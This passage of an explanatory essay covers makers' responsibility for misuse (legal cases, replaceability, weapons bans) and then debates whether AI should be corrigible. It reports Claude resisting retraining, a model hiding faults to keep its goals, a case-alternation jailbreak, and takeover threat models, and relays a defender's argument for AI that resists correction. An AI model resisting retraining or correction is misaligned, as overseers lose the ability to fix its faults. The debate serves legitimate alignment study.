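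If the narrow rule counts only the harm one holder could do, it permits ordinary cars and movable type, forbids nuclear weapons when the builder expects them to spread, and may forbid ammonia synthesis because a holder could be a state at war. If it counts the harm done by all holders together, it probably forbids all four.

| | Cars | Nuclear weapons | Movable type | Ammonia synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
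| Most harm by one user | 86 deaths in Nice, with a lorry; possibly far more through a network of connected cars | Tens of thousands of deaths from one early bomb; many millions from a large arsenal | No direct deaths, but one author could influence many courts | 168 deaths in Oklahoma City; far more if a state uses it to supply a war |
| Total harm | 1.16 million road deaths in 2025 | Perhaps 210,000 deaths by the end of 1945, and the risk of a much worse war | An unknown share of about 45,000 executions for witchcraft and of the deaths in religious wars | An unknown share of the deaths in wars since 1914 |
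| Main benefit | Transport for people, food and goods | Possibly fewer wars between great powers | Cheap books, wider education and probably faster city growth | Food for nearly half the world's population |
| Who ended up in control | More than a billion owners, and sometimes manufacturers or hackers | Nine states | Printers of every opinion, often under censorship | Companies, farmers and governments |
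| Defences | Safer vehicles and roads, speed limits, barriers | Retaliation, treaties and unreliable missile shields | Replies in print, sceptical readers and fair courts | Limits on sales, but little against a state |
| What the builder could have foreseen | Some deaths, but not their number | By 1945, that other states would have the bomb within a few years | That opponents would get presses, but not the *Malleus* | Both fertiliser and explosives |
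| Narrow rule, counting one holder | Permits ordinary cars | Forbids building if the builder expects untrusted holders | Probably permits | May forbid if the builder distrusts the state |
| Narrow rule, counting all holders | Probably forbids | Forbids on the same condition | Probably forbids, if readers' actions count | Probably forbids |

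## Responsibility for other people's misuse, and whether refusal changes anything

Gutenberg never burned anyone as a witch, and other people made the explosives from Haber's ammonia. Makers in this position often say that somebody else chose to do the harm, and that somebody else would have made the thing anyway. Neither excuse counts under the narrow rule.

### Three customers in a knife shop

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described the idea behind the first excuse. If one person creates an opportunity and another freely and knowingly exploits it to do harm, people usually say that the second person caused the harm. Lawyers call the second person's decision an intervening act. If a customer buys a knife and kills his brother with it, the customer, not the shopkeeper, caused the death. It would be different if the shopkeeper had handed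 the knife to a four-year-old, who can't make a free and informed choice.

Suppose a stranger buys a kitchen knife and doesn't say why. The shopkeeper knows that people sometimes commit murder with kitchen knives, but she has no more reason to suspect him than any other customer. She could avoid the risk only by selling no knives, and hardly anyone would blame her for selling him one.

The next customer is shaking with anger. He mutters that his brother has cheated him and asks for the longest knife in the shop. He may just be a cook having a bad day, and a murder is still unlikely, but it is much more likely than with the previous customer. The shopkeeper can easily guard against it by telling him to come back tomorrow. If she sells him the knife and he kills his brother that evening, many people would call her careless.

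A third customer announces that he is going to kill his brother. If the shopkeeper sells him a knife, she knows whom she is helping and what he plans to do. This makes her complicit, meaning that she knowingly contributes to someone else's wrong. On stricter definitions, she is complicit only if she also wants him to succeed, for example if she picks out the sharpest blade because she wants the brother dead.

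All three customers are equally free to decide what to do with the knife, so their freedom can't explain why the shopkeeper is more to blame in the later cases. The cases differ in how likely a murder was, given what she knew, and how easily she could have made it less likely. The intervening act determines who killed the brother, but not whether she should have sold the knife.

American judges have long disagreed about the third case. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), which was about counterfeit money, Judge Learned Hand held that an accomplice must want the crime to succeed. Two years later, in *Backun v. United States*, Judge John Parker thought that knowledge could be enough. He wrote that a man who sold a gun knowing the buyer planned a murder would hardly escape conviction by showing that he had charged the full price.

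A manufacturer that sells millions of knives can be nearly as sure that somebody will commit murder with one as the shopkeeper is with the third customer. Yet few people would call the manufacturer an accomplice, because it can't tell which buyer is dangerous and would have to deprive millions of cooks of their knives to stop the murders. This defence is weaker for products that can do more harm each time they are misused.

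### Where American courts have drawn the line

Four US Supreme Court decisions show how judges have handled makers and suppliers who knew that some customers would break the law. Three are about copyright infringement, which is much less serious than murder, but the companies made much the same excuses.

The earliest case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Sony made the Betamax, a video recorder, and two film studios sued because some Betamax owners were copying their programmes. The studios' own survey found that about three-quarters of owners used the machine at least half the time for "time-shifting", recording a programme to watch it later. Sony's only contact with buyers was at the point of sale, and its instruction booklet warned them about copyright.

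By five votes to four, the court held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for customers' illegal copying, provided the equipment is at least "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Time-shifting was such a use. The children's presenter Fred Rogers had testified that he was glad for families to record his programme, and the two studios together supplied well under 10 per cent of television programming. If they had won, they would have gained control over a machine that people also used to record other people's programmes.

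Under this test, how often people misuse a product matters little if it has a substantial lawful use, so a knife easily passes. But the court noted in a footnote that trademark law forbids continuing to supply a particular merchant known to be breaking the law, and said that Sony was not supplying identified lawbreakers.

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) was about two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, that gave away software for copying files directly between people's computers. A statistician working for the film studios found that nearly 90 per cent of the files available on one network were copyrighted. The lower courts ruled that the companies were not liable because the software also had lawful uses, such as sharing Shakespeare's plays.

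The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Its opinion, available on FindLaw, describes how both companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that the music industry had sued. StreamCast's chief technology officer had said, "The goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued." Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising as people copied more. The court held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the copying that results, even if the device also has lawful uses. The court sent the case back to the lower courts, and Grokster settled and shut down later that year.

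#### Guns in Mexico

In the third case, which involved deaths, Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers in 2021. Mexico has one gun shop and issues fewer than fifty gun permits a year, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *First Circuit Allows Some of Mexico's Claims Against Gun Manufacturers to Move Forward*, but an estimated half a million guns arrive from the United States each year. The Mexican government claimed in its *Comments on the position of the Firearm Industry Trade Association (NSSF)* that 70 to 90 per cent of the guns recovered at its crime scenes had come from the United States.

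A 2005 American law protects gunmakers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products, except when a company knowingly breaks a law about selling guns. Mexico argued that manufacturers had knowingly broken such laws by helping rogue dealers supply drug cartels, and an appeals court let the case go ahead. Everytown Law's *Praecipe to Supplemental Authority* (2024) notes that the judges called government spending on gun crime a "foreseeable and direct consequence" of selling to traffickers.

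The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes the opinion. Justice Elena Kagan had little doubt that some dealers sold guns to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But an ordinary merchant is not liable for his customers' crimes merely because he knows that some of them will commit crimes. He must also do something to promote the crime and "make it his own". Mexico hadn't named any of the rogue dealers, and the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers.

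Kagan contrasted the manufacturers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the court had upheld in 1943. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales was sending one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy knew which customer it was helping, and it pushed him to buy more with discounts on his largest orders and high-pressure sales methods, even after the authorities had warned it that it was supplying doctors who broke the law.

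Mexico had also complained about the guns' design. Some had Spanish names or pictures from Mexican history, which it said appealed to the cartels, and none had serial numbers that criminals couldn't remove. The court replied that law-abiding Hispanic Americans might like the same guns, and that failing to improve a serial number was not the same as joining in a crime. That may be right under accomplice law. But a serial number that couldn't be filed off would have made the guns easier to trace without making them worse for honest owners, so someone weighing harms and benefits could easily think the manufacturers should have added one.

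The decision was also narrow. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the harm was too remote from the sales, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. And because of the 2005 law, Mexico couldn't win just by showing that the manufacturers had been careless.

#### Known offenders on the internet

The most recent case, *Cox v. Sony* (2026), comes closest to the knife seller who knows what her customer is planning. Cox supplies internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over about two years, a company working for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices that someone had used particular connections to copy music illegally. Cox warned and suspended customers, and said this stopped 98 per cent of the copying it was told about. But it cut off only 32 subscribers for copying, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying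 their bills. A jury ordered it to pay $1 billion.

In March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable (opinions on FindLaw). Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a company is liable only if it intended its service to be used for illegal copying. That intent can be proved only by showing that the company encouraged the copying, as in *Grokster*, or designed a service with no substantial lawful use, which was the question in *Sony*. Knowing about the copying and doing too little to stop it is not enough.

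Justice Sonia Sotomayor reached the same result for a different reason. She argued that intent can sometimes follow from knowledge. In her example, if someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, the law could treat him as intending to help even if he hoped nobody would be shot. But Cox knew only which connection someone had used. In a family home the culprit might be a teenager or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, and some connections served thousands of people.

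Legal scholars have criticised the majority's reasoning. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, says it seems to abandon a standard that appeals courts had used for more than fifty years, under which a company could be liable if it knew about the copying and materially contributed to it. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, accuse the majority of mangling the ordinary meaning of "intent". The ruling will probably protect other makers of general-purpose tools too. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, expects that lawsuits against AI companies and online marketplaces whose users infringe copyright will be harder to win.

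### Why the law doesn't settle the moral question

The judges in *Sony* asked what the product could be used for, while those in the other cases asked mainly what the company was trying to bring about. None of these tests measures how much harm a misuse would do or how cheaply the company could have prevented it, although both seemed important in the knife shop. Courts do consider both in other kinds of cases, such as *Larsen v. General Motors*, which was about how well a car protected its driver in a collision.

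Judges have reasons to be lenient that don't apply when builders judge their own conduct. One is that broad liability might drive useful products off the market, a worry Andrew Ng also had about electric motors. Another is that courts might make decisions that belong to legislatures. In the Mexican case, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that the 2005 law left the duties of gunmakers to elected politicians. Her argument is about who should impose those duties, and it doesn't settle what gunmakers ought to do in the meantime.

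The legal answer also depends on the court. Opinio Juris (2023) discusses companies' argument that a brewer isn't responsible for under-age drinking just because it knows that some shops will sell its beer to minors. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered neutral contributions of this kind and held that a helper can be guilty even if the help wasn't specifically directed at a crime. A supplier's moral responsibility can't plausibly depend on whether a US or an international court hears the case, or on whether it is heard before or after *Cox*.

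Courts usually decide whether a particular company must pay for harm that has already happened, and they require proof. Someone deciding whether to build a new weapon can only estimate the harm it might do, and if the worst happens there may be no court left to hear the case. So a builder who would win every lawsuit could still have been wrong to build. The law also sometimes makes a careful manufacturer pay for a defect that nobody could have discovered, so a builder can be liable without having done anything wrong.

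### "If I don't, someone else will"

The knife seller could also excuse the sale by saying that if she turned the angry man away, he might be able to buy the same knife from a shop next door. Norbert Wiener faced a similar problem when he withheld his paper from the missile researcher, knowing that the company could probably get it elsewhere.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in the title of his 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In one of his cases, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says that someone equally able will do it if he refuses. Glover took this replaceability argument more seriously than most moralists do.

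He first separated it from a worse argument, that a contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who come to a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans and eats them. The next week the bandits have scruples, so each one takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager can feel the loss of one bean, so every bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are exactly as hungry as they were the week before.

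Glover concluded that when harm comes in degrees, people are responsible for their share of it even if that share is too small to notice by itself. If a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each has caused a hundredth of it. This rules out many excuses, such as a polluter's claim that his smoke is only one part in a million of the city's. Glover allowed that things are different when the result depends on a sharp threshold, as in an election, where a single vote in a very safe seat may change nothing.

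Dividing the harm doesn't settle the case of the weapons scientist. Although a bandit who stays at home leaves a hundred beans uneaten, a scientist who refuses the work can be replaced, and the weapon may be exactly as deadly as before. Glover therefore looked to side effects, including the example one person sets for others, who then influence more people. If there were no such effects and the replacement was certain, he was inclined to accept the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, because he judged acts largely by their consequences.

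### What refusal can still change

The excuse is usually less than certain, and a replacement usually takes time. Suppose a weapon would kill 500 people a year until a defence against it is ready, forty years from now. Let *r* be the chance that someone else builds it if the first builder refuses, and *d* the number of years that this would take. The expected number of lives that her refusal saves is

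(1 − *r*) × 40 × 500 + *r* × *d* × 500

If *r* is 90 per cent and *d* is two years, the first part comes to 2,000 lives and the second to 900, a total of 2,900. Even if the replacement were certain, a two-year delay would save 1,000 people. People who say that refusal is pointless often have good evidence that someone else will eventually build the same thing, but they talk as if it would happen immediately.

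Refusing can also lead to more deaths. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who hates chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he declines, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research much more eagerly. Suppose that in the example above the eager man would certainly take over after two years and make a weapon that killed 600 people a year. Refusing would then lead to 38 × 600, or 22,800 deaths, while taking the job would lead to 20,000. If only the number of deaths matters, George ought to take the job.

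Reasoning like George's is dangerous because others can so easily adopt it. Two rival laboratories can each honestly believe that the other is the reckless one, and both will then hurry. Replaceability applies to benefits as well as harms, which is easy to forget. Thomas Douglas's formula subtracts what would have happened anyway from both, so a builder who disclaims a weapon because it was inevitable can't take credit for a vaccine that was also inevitable.

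Refusals can spread. Suppose ten chemists could do a job. One will refuse whatever happens, the next will refuse if at least one other person has, the next if at least two have, and so on. All ten refuse. But if the first chemist decides that he is replaceable and accepts, the other nine will accept too, so he is replaceable partly because he accepted. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same arithmetic in 1978 to explain why two nearly identical crowds might behave differently, one rioting and the other going home.

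Something like this happened with drugs for executions. In 2011 the Danish company Lundbeck learned that American prisons were using its sedative pentobarbital to kill prisoners. It told its distributors to stop supplying the prisons, and other manufacturers adopted similar restrictions over the next few years. By 2016 no manufacturer of approved drugs was openly selling them to prisons for this purpose. Several states had to postpone executions, but others found pharmacies that would mix the drugs privately, and in 2024 Alabama began using nitrogen gas. The companies made executions harder to carry out and kept their own products out of most of them, but they didn't end the practice.

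### Whether it can be wrong anyway

Some people think it is beside the point whether refusing would change the outcome. If a hired killer's client has a second killer waiting in case the first declines, the victim will die either way, yet nobody thinks this makes it all right for the first to shoot him. In his Nobel lecture, Alexander Solzhenitsyn wrote that a brave person's part is to refuse to support lies, even if they go on to rule the world. Glover was unconvinced by this attitude because it seems to put keeping one's own hands clean ahead of what happens to everybody else.

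The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a different explanation in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither has made him worse off than he would otherwise have been. But together they have killed him, and Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. On this view neither gunman is excused, and the explanation doesn't rely on clean hands. It is harder to apply when the second person never acts, as with the killer who is merely waiting. In that case it seems simpler to say that the first killer violated the victim's right not to be shot.

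How far this applies to builders depends on how much they resemble the hired killer. The maker of an ordinary electric motor harms nobody himself and doesn't know who will use it to do harm, so it's hard to see what would be wrong with his work if it also made no difference to the outcome. A chemist who fills shells with nerve gas for a government that is already gassing villages is much more like the hired killer. She can't excuse herself by saying that someone else would take the job. John Forge's claim that weapons designers need a justification for the harms they equip others to do applies to her, even if those harms were inevitable.

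### Blinding lasers

Two attempts to give up weapons help test the claim that somebody will always build them. By the early 1990s, several countries were working on portable lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. A Chinese state company was advertising one, the ZM-87, that could reportedly damage eyes two or three kilometres away, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted one. Sweden, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned for a ban. The United States changed its policy in September 1995 and cancelled the rifle laser soon afterwards.

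On 13 October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol that forbids using or transferring lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. More than a hundred countries have joined it, including China, Russia and the United States. China reportedly made only about two dozen ZM-87 lasers before ending production around 2000. In 2003 somebody in North Korea shone a laser, perhaps a ZM-87, at two American helicopters near the border, but the crews were not injured. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale.

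So the replaceability argument can be false even for a weapon that already exists and has manufacturers looking for buyers. But this was a favourable case. An army that can see a soldier well enough to blind him can generally shoot him, so armies lost little by giving up the laser. The protocol also let them keep the lasers they wanted most, those that measure distances, guide bombs and disable optical equipment, and they don't break it if one of these blinds someone by accident. The protocol doesn't expressly forbid developing blinding lasers either, so a government could keep a prototype in a laboratory without violating it.

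### Soviet biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, when it had a working arsenal, and extended this to toxins in 1970. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention then banned developing, producing and stockpiling them. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty documents. Around the time the convention took effect, the Soviet government set up a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat to hide a much larger programme, which by common estimates employed some 60,000 people at its height. Its scientists worked on antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax, and the military kept tonnes of smallpox virus. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat.

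The difference probably arose because Soviet leaders thought biological weapons were worth having and could hide them. Fermenters for anthrax look much like fermenters for vaccines, whereas soldiers with burned retinas would have been hard to explain away. The convention's lack of inspections is a weaker explanation, because the laser protocol has none either. The convention also bans more than the use of weapons, which is mainly what the laser protocol bans. The Soviet Union is not known to have used biological weapons in war after 1972, so if the convention had banned only their use, people might count it as a success.

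The Soviet case shows that a country can give up a terrible weapon, persuade its rival to sign a treaty and still face a bigger arsenal than before, but not that the American refusal changed nothing. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, and nobody knows how large it would have grown in an open race, or how many American strains and methods would have reached other governments. The refusal also had little chance to influence others, because many of the people it might have influenced didn't believe it was real. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after visiting their former weapons sites in December 1991 and finding no programme.

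A junior microbiologist at Biopreparat could have said truthfully that if she resigned, someone else would replace her within the month. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, was also replaceable. But in October 1989 he defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme to British intelligence. The British and American governments then put pressure on Mikhail Gorbachev, inspectors visited some of the sites in 1991, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. Russia has never allowed outsiders into some of the military laboratories, so it is uncertain how completely the programme stopped.

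## The argument applied to controllable AI

The Soviet Union needed thousands of scientists to develop its biological weapons, and Vladimir Pasechnik could expose the programme because he was one of them. A government with a very capable AI might not need so many scientists. If the AI were corrigible, it would also be unlikely to defect. Some people therefore oppose making AI corrigible, although they know an AI nobody can correct might also be dangerous.

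### Who would hold the controls

The defender of the narrow rule arrived at it while arguing against corrigibility. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI pursue the goals people intend), had described a corrigible AI in the first person, as one that would help him correct his mistakes and keep effective control of his resources. The defender asks who that person will be in practice. It might be the head of the company that builds the AI first, though readers tend to imagine themselves or a kindly humanity. The defender thinks it more likely that a government will call AI a matter of national security and take over the researchers.

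The defender argues that whoever wins the most important struggle for control in history will probably be unusually ruthless, and that the struggle may make them worse. A government committee might not be much better, even if its members were decent people, because committees often give orders that their members would not have given alone.

Corrigibility also gives these people more time. If developers permanently fixed an AI's values during training, anyone who wanted it to serve them would have to take over the project before the values were fixed, perhaps without knowing how powerful the AI would be. If the AI is corrigible, people can still change its values later. A general could watch it work for years, realise that whoever controlled it could control the country, and then plan a coup. The defender admits that incorrigibility would not help if the general seized the project early, since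 he could order the researchers to build an AI that obeyed him.

The defender would rather have an AI with good values of its own, which would refuse a tyrant's orders as a good person would. Its makers should give it goals that people could accept without knowing their own place in the world. A training team is also a small group, but the defender trusts it more than a ruler, partly because its members are probably better people. More importantly, they would be choosing principles instead of giving orders. People who have to say what is good tend to choose something others can accept, while a ruler can ask for whatever he wants. The AI might even live up to the principles better than the people who trained it.

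This point has some merit. Thomas Jefferson, who enslaved hundreds of people, wrote that all men are created equal, and later generations used his words against slavery. But a training team has employers, and a company head who could order the team to make an AI obedient could also order it to give the AI values that suited him. The defender's doubts about who will command the AI therefore also apply to the team that trains it.

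### Whether somebody has to rule

A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. If nobody controlled it, the AI would have that power itself. So it seems unfair to compare rule by bad people with no ruler at all, which won't be an option once a superintelligence exists.

The defender accepts this but doubts that an AI would be a much worse ruler than bad people with an obedient AI. Today's systems learn from human writing and behave in recognisably human ways, so one that went wrong might do so in a human way. The defender also thinks that anyone skilful enough to make an AI reliably corrigible could make it good. Obedience used to look easier to achieve than goodness, because people thought they would have to solve moral philosophy before they could teach it to a machine. But current models already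 have a fair idea of what people mean by "good".

However, an AI could know what people mean by "good" without caring about it. One reader objected that training an AI to choose cleverer actions than any person would already makes it less human, so nobody should rely on its resemblance to people. The comparison between a tyrant and a faulty AI also depends on what one fears most. Most tyrants want living subjects, and the defender concedes that people who care most about preventing human extinction may prefer a tyrant.

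Another reader was more hopeful about the tyrant. This reader argued that every past ruler had to worry about assassins, rivals and old age, but a person with an obedient superintelligence might be the safest human being who ever lived. Such a person could be generous while giving up almost nothing, and the reader believes most people are only as selfish as they think they need to be. The defender agreed that rulers might relax over a century, but replied that many people want others to suffer, for example as punishment, and that a ruler could ask the AI to make him cleverer without changing what he wanted.

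Nobody can test this, because no ruler has ever been so secure. Fear can also make rulers behave better. A king who fears riots has a reason to keep bread cheap, and an invulnerable one would have to do it out of kindness. The hopeful reader admitted that the argument is weaker for a committee, whose members would still fear one another, and that several groups with their own obedient superintelligences might fight.

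### Correcting a faulty AI

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defends corrigibility by describing how developers are likely to train the first really dangerous AI, first to predict text, then to answer questions, then to do office work and programming. He compares this with evolution, which selected people for having children but left them wanting sex, careers and coin collections. He thinks the AI will probably end up with a similar jumble of goals, loosely connected to the tasks it was rewarded for.

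Training in good behaviour adds to the jumble, and the lessons may not carry over to new situations. For a while, ChatGPT refused to explain how to make methamphetamine but would answer if the question was written in alternating capital and small letters. Developers hope to find such gaps and train them away, for example by testing a model in a million strange situations. This approach can't work if the model hides its faults to protect the goals it already has. Alexander was writing about an experiment in which Claude resisted retraining.

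The defender's preferred AI would make this problem worse. If its trainers got its values slightly wrong, it would protect the mistaken values along with the good ones. The defender correctly replies that developers also have to get corrigibility right the first time. But corrigibility is only one property, and if an AI has it, people can correct its other mistakes, even if there are many.

Another reader suggested making only the prototypes corrigible. A prototype might wrongly believe that turning it off will cause a plague of giant frogs from the moon, and researchers need to be able to discover this belief and turn the AI off anyway. They could keep the prototype in a guarded laboratory and use it to design less corrigible systems for everyday uses, such as driving cars. This would leave less time for a coup. But the people in the laboratory would control the prototype in the meantime,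 and somebody would have to decide when testing was finished.

The defender also worries about what an AI would learn from training in obedience. A girl whose parents had fitted her with an off switch might conclude that they were cruel, or that she was dangerous. An AI that imitates people could reason the same way and try to escape. The defender makes an exception for current systems, which should leave many decisions to people because they are brilliant in some ways but childish in others. Researchers have found that training a model to misbehave in one way can make it misbehave in others, but this doesn't show that training it to defer has a similar effect.

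### The tradeoff between misalignment and misuse

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers both the danger from faulty AI and the danger from the people who control AI. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI, whose goals differ from the ones its designers intended, may try to take power because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI does what somebody wants, and that person may want to dominate everybody else.

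Simple arithmetic shows how one danger can trade off against the other. Let *f* be the chance that an AI's values are disastrously wrong when its training ends, and *c* the chance that people would find and correct the fault if the AI let them. Let *m* be the chance that the controllers of a sound, corrigible AI use it for something disastrous. If nobody can correct or command an incorrigible AI, its chance of causing a disaster is simply *f*. For a corrigible one, the chance is

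*f*(1 − *c*) + [1 − *f*(1 − *c*)] × *m*

Suppose, for illustration, that *f* is 20 per cent and *c* is 90 per cent. The chance of an uncorrected fault is then 2 per cent, and the corrigible AI is safer overall if *m* is below about 18 per cent. People who trust the likely controllers will think *m* is that low, but people who expect a coup will not. The formula also treats all disasters as equally bad. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than tyranny could accept a higher chance of misuse.

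Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject the philosopher Simon Friederich's suggestion that the tradeoff follows from the meaning of "alignment". An AI is aligned with some group of people, and the people it endangers are those outside the group. If the group included everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody would be outside it. But people want incompatible things, so someone would still have to decide how the AI should settle their disputes.

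Some misaligned AIs might also be less likely to seize power. An AI that aimed to maximise pleasure would always have a use for more resources, whereas one that aimed to arrange a pleasant evening could stop when the evening ended. An AI that relied on habits instead of long plans might also have less use for power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think both ideas deserve research, but they warn that habits can include seizing power, and they expect any AGI to be able to plan.

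They are more pessimistic about current methods. Developers often train a model by asking people to compare its answers and then rewarding the kind those people prefer. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can undo the result with a little further training, so a model that one team has aligned with all of humanity may soon serve someone else. Corrigibility makes this repurposing even easier.

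An AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse might well succeed, given its abilities, but it might be hard to sell because customers want an assistant that does what they ask. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment methods probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call the question speculative and discuss only a few methods.

They put more hope in measures that would reduce both dangers, such as slowing the race between developers, requiring outsiders to assess models before release, and making companies liable for harm. Publishing a model's weights, by contrast, lets independent researchers look for faults and makes power less concentrated, but it also gives a copy to everyone who might misuse the model.

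### An AI that obeys nobody

An incorrigible AI, one that took orders from nobody, would not be fully neutral. It could be neutral between everyone who wanted to command it today and still favour its makers, because it would carry out the choices of the people who trained it. Similarly, if a rich man leaves his fortune to a charity on terms that nobody may alter, the charity carries out his wishes after his death without obeying any living person.

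How far an AI favoured its trainers would depend on the values they chose. An AI trained to protect one company's profits would be far from neutral. One trained to give everybody's interests equal weight would come much closer, but its trainers would still have to decide whether animals count and how much liberty people should give up for safety. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly says that intelligence alone can't settle which tradeoffs its models should make. The company says that if it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

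Fixed values can also go out of date. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which an AI's goals match people's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which they continue to match as people change their minds. Static alignment makes long-term misuse harder, because the misusers' plans may change while the AI's goals stay fixed. But an AI with fixed goals can become misaligned as people's values change. An incorrigible AI built by respectable Europeans in 1750 might still defend slavery and deny women the vote.

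The narrow rule barely applies to an AI that nobody would control, because the rule is about untrusted *people* taking control. Yet an all-powerful AI with bad values could be at least as dangerous as one that served a dictator. To cover this danger, the rule's defender would have to ask builders whether they trust the AI itself as well as the people who might command it.

### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

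People have already misused alignment methods on ordinary chatbots. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that these methods are dual-use, because training that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. They accept that people disagree about where legitimate speech ends, but they think using these methods to violate recognised human rights, or to serve a few powerful people at the expense of billions of users who can't see what has happened, is clearly misuse.

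Much of their evidence comes from China, where rules introduced in August 2023 require AI-generated content to fit "socialist core values". The regulator reportedly tells developers to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, as well as a set of 5,000 to 10,000 that it must refuse to answer. About half of the questions in the second set concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chatbots such as DeepSeek refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Researchers found that some Western models also avoided sensitive subjects when people wrote to them in simplified Chinese, because censors had already shaped much of the text the models learned from.

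Private owners can do something similar. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, and its politics soon moved closer to his. The company apparently did this by changing the system prompt, hidden instructions given to the model before each conversation. After one of these changes, an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok praised Hitler, which Musk presumably didn't want.

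These cases support the defender's prediction that people in charge of an AI will use it for their own ends. They are weaker evidence that alignment research made the censorship possible. China was censoring search engines long before it had chatbots, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can ban the models it dislikes. Changing a system prompt also takes hardly any research. Better alignment methods could still make censorship harder to notice, because people can usually tell when a website is missing but may not notice what a chatbot leaves out of a fluent answer.

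Ball and Hackemann nevertheless want alignment research to continue. They cite reports of suicides after conversations with badly aligned chatbots, expect that models without safeguards would help criminals and terrorists, and think alignment will matter more as AI acts with less supervision. They recommend that companies tell independent auditors how they train their models, and that researchers develop tests for political bias and suppressed information that work without a company's cooperation. Competition would let users switch from a censored model to another, but this is little help in a country where every model needs government approval.

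A more libertarian view is that people should be glad jailbreaks exist. A jailbreak is a trick for getting past a model's restrictions, and it can help a dissident the way a virtual private network helps people get round internet censorship. It would also help a poisoner, so helping dissidents seems a poor reason to leave every safeguard weak.

The defender's alternative has a similar problem. A government could give an AI a censor's values using much the same methods that developers would use to give one good values. If that AI resisted correction, a later, better government would have no easy way to repair it.

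### Nielsen's case against alignment as a goal

Nielsen thinks the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give to anyone or anything, and that arguing over who controls it misses this. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Some of its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse and tried to use chemical and biological weapons. They killed far fewer people than they hoped to, partly because they lacked skill. A superintelligence could supply the skill that such groups lack.

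A well-aligned AI would refuse to help people who want to misuse it, but Nielsen expects others to adapt the same alignment methods to build AIs that would help. This is a problem for the defender's saintly AI as well as the corrigible kind. However good its values, the saintly AI could protect people from other AIs only by stopping anyone from building or using a dangerous one, which would mean ruling over people.

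Nielsen calls alignment a form of "market-supplied safety". Companies pay for it because customers want products that behave reliably, and more reliable products help pay for more powerful ones. So he thinks alignment researchers reduce some risks but also speed up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Meanwhile, few people will pay to stop dangerous technologies from spreading. He concludes that if AI's power is itself the fundamental problem, working on alignment will ultimately be counterproductive.

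Several readers disagreed. One suggested training AI not to develop technologies that human institutions can't cope with. This reader pointed out that people foresaw the danger of mirror life before anyone could make it, and a superintelligence should be even better at such predictions. Another thought protective measures only delay the danger, whereas an aligned superintelligence could provide lasting safety. A third argued that American and Chinese companies are racing towards superintelligence whatever alignment researchers do, and that alignment research is the only organised effort to make the result friendly to people.

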